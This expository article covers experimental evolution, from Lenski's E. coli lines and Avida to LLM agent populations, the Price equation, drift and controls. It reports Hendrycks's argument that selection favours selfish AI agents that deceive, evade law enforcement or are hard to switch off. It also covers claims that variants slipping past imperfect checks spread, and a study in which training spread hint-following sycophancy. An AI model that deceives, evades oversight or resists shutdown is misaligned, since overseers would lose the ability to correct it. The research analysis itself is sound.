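# Experimental evolution with populations of language model agents

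## Evolution experiments in microbes, and the claims about AI they might test

In experimental evolution, biologists let populations reproduce for many generations under controlled conditions and record how they change. Much of the work uses microbes, because bacteria can divide several times a day and a small flask holds hundreds of millions of them. *Experimental Evolution as an Underutilized Tool for Studying Beneficial Animal–Microbe Interactions* (Hoang, Morran and Gerardo, 2016) places the method between theory and the study of wild populations. An experimenter can set the size of a population, change one feature of its environment, and run several copies in parallel to see whether they reach the same outcome.

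Since about 2023, researchers have run comparable experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text in response to a written instruction, or prompt. An agent is a language model that acts over a series of steps, for example by playing a game, trading, or writing and running code. In most of these experiments, the underlying model, called the base model, stays the same while a piece of inherited text evolves. This text, which may be a prompt, a strategy or a short program, acts as a genome and changes as it passes from one generation of agents to the next. Researchers are interested partly because evolution can produce better prompts, and partly because AI safety researchers and evolutionary biologists have warned that AI systems may come under natural selection, which could push them towards traits nobody wants.

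### The conditions for natural selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the traits that differ (heredity), and some variants leave more copies of themselves than others (selection, or differential fitness). When all three hold, the population tends to shift towards the variants that leave more copies.

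In a flask of bacteria with little sugar, a chance error in copying DNA may let one cell grow slightly faster than its neighbours. Its daughters inherit the error and grow faster too, so by the time the sugar runs out they make up a larger share of the flask than they did that morning. National Geographic described the bacteria in Richard Lenski's laboratory at Michigan State University in much these terms. If the first cell had grown fast only because it lay where sugar was plentiful, its daughters would not have inherited the advantage, and it would not have spread. If the error had made no difference to growth, its share of the flask would have risen or fallen by luck, which biologists call drift.

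Nothing in the conditions refers to cells or DNA, and an equation by George Price states the same logic without any biology. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who criticize the warning about AI, agree in *The Selfish Machine* that selection can run on any material that meets the conditions. But the conditions are easy to meet, and knowing that they hold is not enough to work out how fast a population will change, in which direction, or whether some other force will outweigh selection. Biologists run experiments to find out.

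### Twelve flasks of *E. coli*

Lenski began the best-known microbial evolution experiment, the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, in 1988. According to UT Austin, which housed it from 2022 to 2025, he wanted to know how repeatable evolution was. He founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain and gave them the same food at the same temperature. Because the populations began almost identical and live under identical conditions, lasting differences between them come from chance in which mutations occurred, in what order, and which survived while still rare.

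Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, describe how a researcher each day moves 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium, a 100-fold dilution. The cells then double about 6.6 times (2 to the power 6.6 is roughly 100) before the glucose runs out. The researcher does not select the better bacteria. The transfer leaves behind 99% of the cells regardless of their traits, and a faster-growing type becomes more common only because it has more descendants in the flask at the time of transfer.

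The Long-Term Evolution Experiment had reached 82,000 generations when it resumed at Michigan State on 10 September 2025, according to its *Return of the coli* (2025), and the team froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. The experiment usually adds about 2,400 generations a year.

Freezing the bacteria is as important to the experiment as growing them. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the team stores a sample of each population in glycerol at −80 °C, which the cells survive. Harvard Gazette's *Evolution in real time* (2014) aptly compared the freezer to a time machine, since a researcher can thaw bacteria from any stage and grow them alongside their distant descendants.

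That is how the team measures fitness. Researchers mix an evolved population with a reference strain in equal volumes and spread a little of the mixture on a plate, where one type forms red colonies and the other white. The colour depends on a mutation in a gene for using arabinose, a sugar absent from the flasks, so it labels the cells without helping or hurting them. After a day or more of growth together the researchers plate the mixture again and count. Relative fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates:

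*w* = ln(*E*₁ / *E*₀) / ln(*A*₁ / *A*₀)

Here *E*₀ and *E*₁ are the numbers of evolved cells at the start and the end, *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the same for the ancestor, and the end numbers are corrected for any dilution in between. Suppose the two types start in equal numbers and the mixture grows 100-fold, after which three-quarters of the cells are of the evolved type. The evolved cells have multiplied 150-fold and the ancestors 50-fold, so *w* is ln 150 / ln 50, or about 1.28. This means the evolved cells grow 28% faster in that environment, but it doesn't show how they would fare in another.

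To test whether a population in an unchanging flask runs out of improvements, Lenski and colleagues compared two curves that an earlier study had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. One levels off at a fitness of about 1.70. The other, *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950, where *w* is fitness and *t* is in generations, slows down but has no ceiling. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the bacteria gained 5.1% in fitness, compared with predictions of 1.3% from the levelling curve and 3.9% from the unbounded one.

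The team ran more than 1,100 competitions to detect changes that small, but when testing the curves they counted nine data points, one for each population that still suited the assay. A thousand measurements of one population give a very precise estimate of its fitness but almost no evidence about whether a second population would have evolved the same way.

### Replaying the citrate story

The medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* ordinarily cannot feed on when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations could feed on it. By generation 31,500, cells able to do so had appeared in one population, which grew much larger with this second food source.

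The decisive mutation might have been extremely rare, so that it could have occurred in any of the populations at any time and arose in this one by chance. Or it might have worked, or become likely, only in cells that already carried certain earlier mutations. A single event could not distinguish these explanations, but the frozen samples allowed researchers to repeat the evolution. In a 2008 paper, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported reviving cells from many stages of the population's history and letting them evolve again. If the mutation were merely rare, early and late samples should have had the same small chance of producing citrate users. About 8.4 trillion ancestral cells produced none, and neither did some 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. The ability reappeared only in lines from later samples, so some enabling change had occurred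 by around generation 20,000.

The rise in fitness is therefore repeatable, since it occurred in every population the team has measured, while the use of citrate depended on one population's history. An observer of that population alone, without the eleven parallel flasks and the frozen ancestors, might have concluded that *E. coli* on this diet naturally evolves to eat citrate.

Barrick (2025), in *LTEE Updates*, published the lab manager Alexa Morton's account of finding red colonies at generation 80,500 in a population that should have produced only white ones. She suspected contamination, but DNA sequencing ruled it out. The cells had exactly reversed the marker mutation that separated the two founding types in 1988. Fewer than 300 generations later, she counted 54 red colonies and no white ones. Colour makes no difference to growth in the flasks, so Morton inferred that the reversal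 had arisen in cells with some beneficial mutation and spread with it. Someone who tracked only colour would have wrongly concluded that selection favoured red.

### From cells to software

Evolution in software is older than language models. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which short programs copy themselves in a computer's memory with occasional errors. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes how the programs became shorter, because the only pressure was to copy quickly and a short program takes less time to copy. Some programs then began to run the copying code in neighbouring programs, which let them shrink further. Ray called these programs parasites, and he had neither written one nor set up a reward for parasitism.

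Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, turned the idea into a tool for experiments. Each "digital organism" is a loop of instructions with its own simulated processor. It reproduces by copying itself, one instruction at a time, into a new stretch of memory, and the copying step occasionally inserts a random instruction instead of the right one. The programs compete for memory and processor time. An experimenter can grant extra processor time to programs that carry out a logical operation on numbers from their environment, which lets them copy themselves sooner. Fortuna (2022) points out in *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* that the system has replication, heritable variation and differential fitness, which is everything that evolution requires.

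Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami used Avida in 2003 to test whether a complicated function could evolve in programs that at first could only copy themselves. The hardest function, "equals", compares two numbers digit by digit. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler functions also earned processor time, and in none of 50 when only "equals" was rewarded. The software records every ancestor, and O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, reports that the researchers could trace the whole line of descent from simple copiers to programs that performed complex functions, including some damaging mutations that turned out to be essential steps.

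Biologists have disagreed about whether evolution in computer programs is real evolution. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, insist that it is evolution and not a simulation of it, because the programs vary, inherit, and survive according to what they do. The geneticist Francisco Ayala objected, in O'Neill's article, that "Computers can give you only what you put in". Lenski's view was that Avida is both an instance of evolution and a model of it, and these claims need separate defences. A population of prompts under selection is also an instance of evolution, but that doesn't make it a good model of anything outside the computer that runs it.

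### The argument that selection will favour selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, makes the most influential case for expecting natural selection among AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are right, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

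To support the premise about AI development, Hendrycks argues that it meets Lewontin's conditions. AI agents will vary, because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different ends. They will have heredity, which he calls retention, because developers build new systems by modifying old ones, training them on the same data or imitating a rival's success. Agents need not literally reproduce, as long as each version resembles the one before. Some agents will also spread more widely than others, because people adopt and copy what works. His example is the web browser. Google Chrome gained users through features that its competitors then copied, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its successor on the technology underlying Chrome. Nobody planned this sequence as a whole, although people made each decision in it.

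Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it increases an agent's own propagation, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite with no intentions, does this by driving an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow both. In his main AI example, one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has a few more options, so it will sometimes earn more money, and companies that use such agents will grow or be imitated. He expects agents that are awkward to switch off, or that merely seem useful to their owners, to spread in the same way.

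An agent with more options does better only where the gains from using them outweigh the fines, lost customers and bans that follow, which the illustration leaves mostly in the background. Hendrycks lists usefulness, along with deception and self-preservation, among the traits that help an AI system spread, so on his own account selection could pull in more than one direction. He does not deny that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, but he argues that the mechanisms behind it in animals, such as kinship and the return of favours, will do little to protect humans from machines that no longer need them. That claim is about particular conditions, which researchers could try varying.

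The argument also doesn't require the agent to aim at its own spread or the developer to want a selfish agent. The point about developers matters more for policy, because it implies that good intentions at some companies are no protection if less careful rivals outcompete them.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish two scenarios by who controls the copying. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and humans no longer have that control.

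Müller and his co-authors hold that ecosystem conditions reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems such as Tierra. They do not consider breeding safe either. A summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research (*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*), gives two reasons. First, imperfect control over reproduction selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Second, farmers bred livestock for traits that did not affect whether humans could control them, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which does. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so a rare and catastrophic fault may pass every test. It responds to Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), which accepts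 that AI systems reproducing without supervision would be dangerous but disputes that present systems are close to doing so.

### What a laboratory can test

To be useful to an experimenter, these claims need to be stated so that a result could count against them. Something like the following would work.

- When agents vary, pass on their inherited text and leave unequal numbers of copies, the population moves towards whatever raises the number of copies, and moves further than it would if survival were random.
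- When helping others costs an agent copies, selfish variants displace helpful ones.
- Harmful traits spread even though neither the agents' instructions nor the rule for survival mentions them.
- When an imperfect check governs copying, variants that slip past the check spread faster than variants that meet its purpose.

The claim about movement under selection is worth testing in language models, though it would be too safe to test in bacteria. Many of these experiments introduce mutations by asking a language model to rewrite a prompt, and the model makes some kinds of changes more often than others. If it tends to restore politeness and fairness when it rewrites a ruthless strategy, it could undo the effect of selection in every generation. It could also introduce ruthlessness that an observer would wrongly attribute to selection.

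Whether selfish variants win is an open question. Biologists know of conditions that favour cooperation and conditions that destroy it, and an experimenter can build either kind into a game, for example by letting agents meet repeatedly or learn one another's reputations. A single outcome therefore settles little. The experimenter needs a set of runs, changing one condition and holding the rest fixed. Lenski and his colleagues did this in Avida when they withdrew the rewards for the simpler functions.

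Ruling out intention is mostly a matter of experimental design. If an experimenter instructs agents to make money at any cost, the experimenter has asked for the ruthless behavior that follows. The base model is a subtler problem. Its training text is full of human stories about ruthless competitors, so an agent may act like one in the first generation, before any selection has taken place.

No experiment of this kind can establish that the three conditions hold in the world, or hold strongly enough to matter, because the experimenter writes them into the code. The experimenter decides that prompts get copied, how many survive each round, and on what grounds. Selection in such a population is not evidence of selection among commercial AI products, just as Lenski's daily transfers are not evidence that bacteria in the human gut are diluted a hundredfold every day. Hendrycks's premise that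 natural selection may come to dominate AI development depends on how closely companies, governments and users base one system on another, what makes them keep a system, and how far deliberate training and regulation override these influences. Evidence for it would have to come from records of what people build and deploy.

Even a sound result about what follows from an experiment's conditions may not hold under other conditions. Hoang and colleagues cite experiments on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. In a rich laboratory medium, selection on the two pushed steadily in one direction, but in soil it favoured different types at different times, depending on how common each was. An economic game with a dozen agents differs from a market at least as much as the laboratory medium differs from soil.

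Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful but say that regulators cannot act on it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing how evolvable a deployed system is, including the whole arrangement of agents around a model as well as the model itself. Laboratory experiments can measure some of the relevant quantities, such as how faithfully a language model preserves an instruction when it rewrites it, but others can only be measured in deployment, such as how often an agent's instructions descend from another agent's and who approved the copy.

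## How to tell selection from copying bias and chance

Suppose a population of agents plays an economic game, high-scoring agents pass on their strategies, and after ten generations the average agent gives away more than it did at the start. Selection may have caused the rise, because generous agents scored higher and left more copies. But the language model that writes the new strategies may have made each one slightly more generous than the last, regardless of which agents survived. And in a population of a dozen agents, the chance survival of a few can change the average a lot. A graph of average giving over time looks much the same in each case, so the experimenter has to design the experiment to separate the causes.

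### The parts of an experiment

If the inherited text is the genome, the agent's behaviour, such as the share of its money that it donates, is the phenotype, meaning its observable traits. Researchers call the step that rewrites the text the mutation operator. A survival rule then determines which agents stay and whose texts the program copies. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, for instance, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) remove agents that go bankrupt and replace them with altered copies of successful ones.

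The base model turns an agent's text into behaviour, somewhat as a cell's machinery turns genes into proteins, but it also has strong tendencies of its own. Told to "be fair", one model might give away half its money and another a tenth. In many experiments the same model also rewrites the agents' text, so its tendencies affect both how an agent acts and how the agent's text changes.

Selection has no lasting effect on a trait that copies do not inherit, so experimenters also need to check whether the trait is inherited. The simplest way is to plot the donations of copies against those of their parents.

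### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation that divides any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a remainder. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in this form:

change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean(*w*) + E(*w*Δ*z*) / mean(*w*)

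Each agent in the parent generation has a trait *z*, such as the percentage it donates, and leaves *w* copies in the next generation, counting itself if it survives. Δ*z* is the average trait of those copies minus the parent's trait.

The selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the covariance of copies and trait. It equals the average of *wz* minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. It is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the two are unrelated.

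E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average, over all parents, of the change in the trait during copying multiplied by the number of copies. Each change is multiplied this way because it enters the next generation once per copy, so a parent without copies contributes nothing. Biologists call this the transmission term. When copying itself shifts the trait, the term measures mutation bias. Dividing both terms by mean(*w*) removes the effect of population growth, since a population doubles without any selection if every agent leaves two copies.

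The derivation starts with the new average, which is the average of *z* + Δ*z* over the parents, weighted by each parent's number of copies, or E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)) / mean(*w*). Subtracting the old average leaves the selection term, [E(*wz*) − mean(*w*) × mean(*z*)] / mean(*w*), plus E(*w*Δ*z*) / mean(*w*).

Suppose four agents donate 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, an average of 50. They leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies respectively, so mean(*w*) is 1, and each copy donates 5 percentage points less than its parent. The average of *w* times *z* is (0 + 40 + 60 + 160) / 4 = 65, and subtracting 50 gives a selection term of 15. The transmission term is (0 − 5 − 5 − 10) / 4 = −5. Selection adds 15 points and copying removes 5, so the mean rises by 10. The new generation matches this result, with copies that donate 35, 55, 75 and 75 percent, an average of 60.

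### The same rise without selection

If each of the four agents instead leaves exactly one copy, and each copy donates 10 percentage points more than its parent, the new generation donates 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, again an average of 60. There is no selection, because every agent leaves the same number of copies. If the copying bias is large enough, the average can rise by 10 points even while selection works against generosity.

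| Case | Copies left by the agents donating 20, 40, 60 and 80% | Change in each copy | Selection term | Transmission term | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for generosity | 0, 1, 1, 2 | −5 | +15 | −5 | 60% |
| No selection | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +10 | 0 | +10 | 60% |
| Selection against generosity | 2, 1, 1, 0 | +25 | −15 | +25 | 60% |

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, makes the same point with three simulations of 1,000 singers, each of whom learns a style from five members of the previous generation. The songs become more predictable over 20 generations in all three simulations, and the curves are almost indistinguishable even though the causes differ. In the first, singers with simple songs attract more pupils. In the second, pupils choose teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In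 the third, pupils prefer virtuosos with complicated songs but simplify the songs so much that average complexity still falls.

Nettle argues that biologists can usually take the transmission term to be about zero, because the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA encodes. They can therefore read a sustained change in one direction as a sign of selection. But content affects how people pass on songs or stories and how a language model rewrites a strategy, so inferring selection from a trend is unsafe here.

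A flat curve is also hard to interpret. An earlier article in Frank's series, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), treats the case in which selection improves a trait and transmission degrades it until the two balance. If selection adds 5 points of generosity in each generation and rewriting removes 5, the average stays the same even though generous agents keep leaving more copies. Replacing the rewriting model with one that copies more accurately might then make generosity rise under a survival rule that had seemed to have no effect.

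### What the equation can and cannot do

Because the derivation uses only definitions, the equation holds for every population but makes no predictions about any of them. Frank reports that Matthijs van Veelen and his co-authors, as a criticism, compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that you must always score one goal more than your opponent. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) replies that a child learning football needs to be told exactly that. In Gardner's view, the equation defines selection, and predictions have to come from a model of the particular case.

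To calculate the two terms, an experimenter needs to record which agents descend from which, how many copies each agent left, and the trait of every parent and copy. Someone who logs only population averages cannot calculate the terms afterwards.

The transmission term includes every cause of change in the average except differences in the number of copies. Frank gives lightning and new sources of food as examples. In a population of agents, it would include a company's unannounced change to the base model, or a change in how agents behave because their opponents have changed. A large transmission term therefore shows that something other than selection moved the average, but that may not have been the rewriting step.

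A positive selection term also does not show that the trait *caused* agents to leave more copies. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that earned a reward. The population is the model's possible responses, and a response's fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The transmission term is zero for a trait visible in the response itself, such as flattery, because the same response is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it.

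Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a supposed user, and rewarded only correct answers. When hints were right half the time or more, some runs produced models that followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. This happened in one of three runs at 50% hint accuracy, and in two of three at both 75% and 90%. When hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints, the effect stayed near zero. Following the hint had spread because it often coincided with a correct answer. Averaged over the runs in each condition, the estimate from the Price equation came within 0.016 of the measured change. They present this as a way to account for past changes, because a forecast would also need a theory of how the covariance changes during training.

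### Chance in small populations

The equation has another limitation, which matters a good deal with only a dozen or so agents. If *w* is the number of copies each agent actually left, the selection term includes luck. Suppose that in the four-agent example each member of the new generation copies a parent picked at random. There are 256 equally likely ways to pick the four parents, and in 35 of them the selection term is 15 or more. Chance alone would therefore produce a selection term at least as large as the one in the example about one time in seven. Gardner's remedy is to define fitness as the expected number of copies an agent leaves, averaged over everything that might have happened. Experimenters can't observe that average, but they can estimate it by repeating the process.

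The expected effect of chance is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a fraction *p* of *N* agents carry a variant that doesn't affect survival, and that each agent in the next generation is a copy of a randomly chosen parent. This is the Wright-Fisher model, the standard model of drift. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* gives the variance of the variant's share after one generation as *p*(1 − *p*) / 2*n* for *n* organisms with two copies of each gene. An agent carries one copy of its text, so the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*. The square root of this variance is the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the random change.

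For a variant at a frequency of one half, the standard deviation of the change due to chance in one generation is √(0.25 / 20), or about 0.11, with 20 agents and √(0.25 / 12), or about 0.14, with 12. A useless variant could easily go from 50% of a 12-agent population to about 64% or 36% in a single generation.

These changes accumulate because each generation starts where the last one ended. After ten generations the standard deviation is about 0.32 with 20 agents and 0.38 with 12, and many populations will have lost one of the variants. In *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022) simulated populations of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, each starting with a variant at one half. The smallest populations soon diverge, and the variant is equally likely to take over or disappear. The largest barely change in 100 generations, though they would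 eventually diverge just as far.

The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, which can be smaller than the number of agents. It is the size of the simple random-copying population that would drift at the same rate. For a population of constant size, Deffner and colleagues give it as (*N* − 1) / σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of copies that individuals leave. If five of 20 agents leave four copies each and the rest leave none, the variance is 3 and the effective size is 19 / 3, or a little over 6. For a trait that is unrelated to success and starts at a frequency of one half, the standard deviation of the change in frequency over one round rises from 0.11 to 0.20. Copying only the best few agents selects strongly, but it also spreads accidental features of their texts. Replacing only one or two agents at a time slows drift per round.

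As a rule of thumb, drift overwhelms selection when a variant's advantage is smaller than one divided by the effective population size. This threshold is 5% for an effective size of 20 and about 17% for an effective size of 6. A 1% advantage has a large effect in a flask with hundreds of millions of bacteria, but drift would hide it in most populations of language model agents.

### Controls

A neutral control is the most direct way to measure mutation bias. The experimenter keeps the starting texts, the rewriting instruction and the replacement rate, but picks survivors and parents at random. Any consistent trend across such runs must come from something other than selection. Pilgrim and colleagues included a neutral control in their market experiment for this reason. *Selection for long and short sleep duration in Drosophila melanogaster* describes a similar approach in biology. The researchers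 bred fruit flies for long or short sleep, but also kept control populations and compared genetic changes in them with simulated drift. They ran each simulation 10,000 times, with an estimated effective population size of about 42 flies.

Subtracting the neutral curve from the selected one can misestimate the effect of selection, because mutation bias may depend on the text that the model is rewriting. Suppose the model adds 10 percentage points to the donations of agents that give less than half and removes 10 from those of agents that give more. In a neutral population spread evenly around 50%, these changes cancel and the model looks unbiased, but in a selected population that has reached 80%, it removes 10 points from every copy. It is safer to measure the difference between parents and copies in the selected runs too, or to start additional neutral runs from texts that selection has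 already changed.

Replicate runs help control for drift. Under drift alone, a trait would be about as likely to rise as to fall in each run, so five runs would all move in the same direction one time in 16, and ten runs one time in 512. Measuring more agents within a run is no substitute for more runs, because the agents share ancestors. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* describes an experiment designed to separate adaptation, chance and history. It followed 192 populations for 2,000 generations, with three populations from each of 16 strains in each of four environments. More runs do not help separate selection from mutation bias, because mutation bias, like selection, pushes every run in the same direction.

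Another test is to have agents from the first and last generations play against the same fixed set of opponents. This matters in any game where an agent's behaviour depends on the other players. An agent with the strategy "give what your partner last gave" donates more among generous agents than among mean ones, even though its text is the same. If it donates more in generation ten than in generation one, its opponents may be the reason. Testing against fixed opponents also avoids an error caused by regression to the mean. Agents that survive a game are partly lucky in it, so if the experimenter measures their trait in that same game, their copies will seem to have lost some of it even when the copying was exact.

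Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, admit that a bias towards generosity in the writing of new strategies might explain some of the cooperation they observed. To test this, they propose comparing new agents against a fixed background population. Biologists have used the same method with worms. In *Reproductive system, temperature, and genetic background effects in experimentally evolving populations*, the researchers could not tell evolved worms from ancestral ones by sight, so they let each kind compete separately against a standard strain with a fluorescent marker and then compared the scores.

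The choice of background affects the answer, so using more than one is wise. In *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, researchers tested bacteria after 91 days of evolution, both in the kind of vessel where they had evolved and in the other kind. The equivalent for agents would be to test an evolved strategy among its contemporaries, among the founders, and among opponents from a separate run.

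Replaying a run from saved populations, as Lenski's group did to study citrate-eating bacteria, shows how far the outcome was already determined by a given generation. Suppose a run ended in cooperation. If nearly every replay from the first generation also ends in cooperation, the founding texts largely determined the outcome. If only replays from generation six onwards do, a change between the first and sixth generations made cooperation likely, and the researcher can look for it in the texts from those generations.

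Finally, the experimenter can swap the base model. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, cooperation rose with one company's model and fell with another's under the same rules, so a result from a single model is weak evidence about agents in general. The base model usually both plays the game and rewrites the texts, so it helps to swap the model in each role separately. If the trend disappears when a different model does the rewriting, mutation bias is a likely cause. If evolved texts produce the same behaviour in a model that took no part in their evolution, the text itself carries the trait; otherwise, the texts may have adapted to quirks of the original model.

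### Language models and microbes as experimental material

Language models are in some respects much easier to work with than microbes. The inherited text is in ordinary language, so a researcher can read what changed between a parent and its copy. A microbiologist has to sequence DNA and then work out what a mutation does, which may take months. The researcher still has to test how a changed prompt affects behaviour, because a prompt that recommends "strategic generosity" might produce either generous or stingy agents.

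The program that runs an experiment with language model agents can record every parent and copy, as in Avida. Biologists have to mark lines of bacteria or yeast to follow many of them in one flask. *Changes in the distribution of fitness effects and adaptive mutational spectra* used barcodes, short stretches of DNA that identify each line. The researchers pooled the evolved clones, mixed them with a revived ancestor in a ratio of one to nine, and sampled the mixture over four cycles of growth.

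Exact records help only if each new agent has clear parents. In Vallinder and Hughes's design, each new agent receives the strategies and scores of all the survivors and writes its own strategy. Frank allows for several parents by giving each a fraction of the offspring, but nobody knows the right fractions here, since the new agent may have drawn mostly on one strategy. Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith as saying that with too many parents, there are no parents at all. An experimenter who wants to calculate the Price terms is better off giving each new agent a single parent.

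The texts, at least, are also easier to store than bacteria. A saved prompt is identical when a researcher reloads it, and saving a whole population costs almost nothing. Frozen bacteria need a working freezer and time to recover before a test. In the experiment with the 192 populations, the researchers grew thawed samples for 24 hours in a rich broth and another 24 hours in the test environment before competition began.

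Replaying an experiment also requires the model, and most of these experiments use models that run on a company's computers. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Anthropic has committed to keeping the model they used unchanged for its lifetime. Once a company retires a model, nobody outside it can replay the experiment, even with every prompt intact. Researchers can avoid this by using models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are public and can be stored alongside the prompts. Even then, a replay will not usually be identical, because experimenters let the model choose its words partly at random. Vallinder and Hughes relied on that randomness for the variation among their strategies and noted that not every company lets users fix it.

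The most basic difference between bacteria and language models is the source of variation. Bacterial mutations do not arise because they would be useful, whereas a language model reads the text it is changing and produces a version that is plausible given its training. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured the consequences by removing selection. They gave a model a small program for steering an agent around a grid, asked for a mutated version, accepted any valid program it returned, and repeated this 300 times to form a chain. They ran 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs.

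In 87% of the chains that Gurkan and colleagues ran, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures in 300 steps. A conventional operator, which replaces a random piece of the program with a random new piece, produced about 143. Over 30 chains, a request for "a small mutation" led to an average of 1.7 structures, while a request for "exploratory modifications" led to 140. The number also varied with the base model, although that comparison had only one chain for each combination of model and wording. These results show that many copies of a text may contain much less variation for selection to act on than one would expect from their number, and that unrelated runs may resemble each other because the same model wrote them. They don't show a bias towards any particular behaviour, because the study looked at the form of programs and not at what the programs did.

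Variation is even less blind when the rewriting model knows the purpose of the text. If the prompt explains the game and asks for a good strategy, the model can work out an improvement before any agent has played. Nettle associates this kind of change with Lamarck, who held that organisms change in the direction of their needs. Darwin showed that apparent design could arise without such directed change, through selection among variants that had no tendency to improve. Experimenters who want to know what selection alone can do therefore have reason to withhold the rules of the game from the rewriting model.

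## Chains of copying without selection

An experimenter can isolate the effect of copying by giving a language model a text with an instruction such as "rephrase this", passing the result to a fresh instance of the model with the same instruction, and repeating this for dozens of steps. Each text produces exactly one copy, whatever it contains, so a trend that recurs across many chains belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

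Psychologists have run such chains with people since the 1930s, and the children's game of telephone works the same way. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) repeated five of the human experiments with ChatGPT. They asked the January 2023 version to shorten a story, then gave it the summary to shorten again, and stopped after three steps. They ran five chains per experiment.

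In a story about a flight to Australia, the summaries kept bad events, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, more often than good ones, such as a move to business class. In the same story, a man took an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft, and ChatGPT mostly resolved such ambiguous details negatively. The largest effect came from a report on running shoes, in which warnings about sprained ankles survived more often than remarks about smell or fit. People in the original experiments had shown much the same preferences. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the model's preferences to its training text, which was written by people who share them. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so the later steps in these chains revealed little more.

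### Attractors

Longer chains and looser instructions produce different results. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started with 20 human-written texts: scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. In each chain, one of six models repeatedly followed one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. The study ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of text, model and instruction, for a total of 1,800 chains. Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language, from 0 to 1), positivity (from −1 to 1), reading difficulty and length.

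If texts from many different starting points drift towards the same value, that value is an attractor. The term comes from a school of cultural evolution research that explains the stability of myths and customs mainly by the way people transform them in passing them on, and gives selection a smaller role. To locate an attractor, Perez and colleagues fit a straight line to the first and last texts of the chains:

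final value = *a* + *s* × starting value

When the slope *s* is 0, every chain is expected to end at the same value wherever it began, but when *s* is close to 1, differences between the starting texts persist. The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*, and its position is *a* / (1 − *s*), where *a* is the line's intercept. A text that starts at this position is expected to end there too. Suppose *a* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4 for positivity. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 ends at −0.02 and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.66, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.7 to 0.68. The attractor has a strength of 0.6 and lies at 0.5, and another 50 steps would bring both texts closer to it.

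The fitted line allows for only one attractor, which isn't always realistic. In chains run on two of Meta's Llama 3 models, the positivity scores formed two clusters, so a single attractor placed between them would describe few of the texts.

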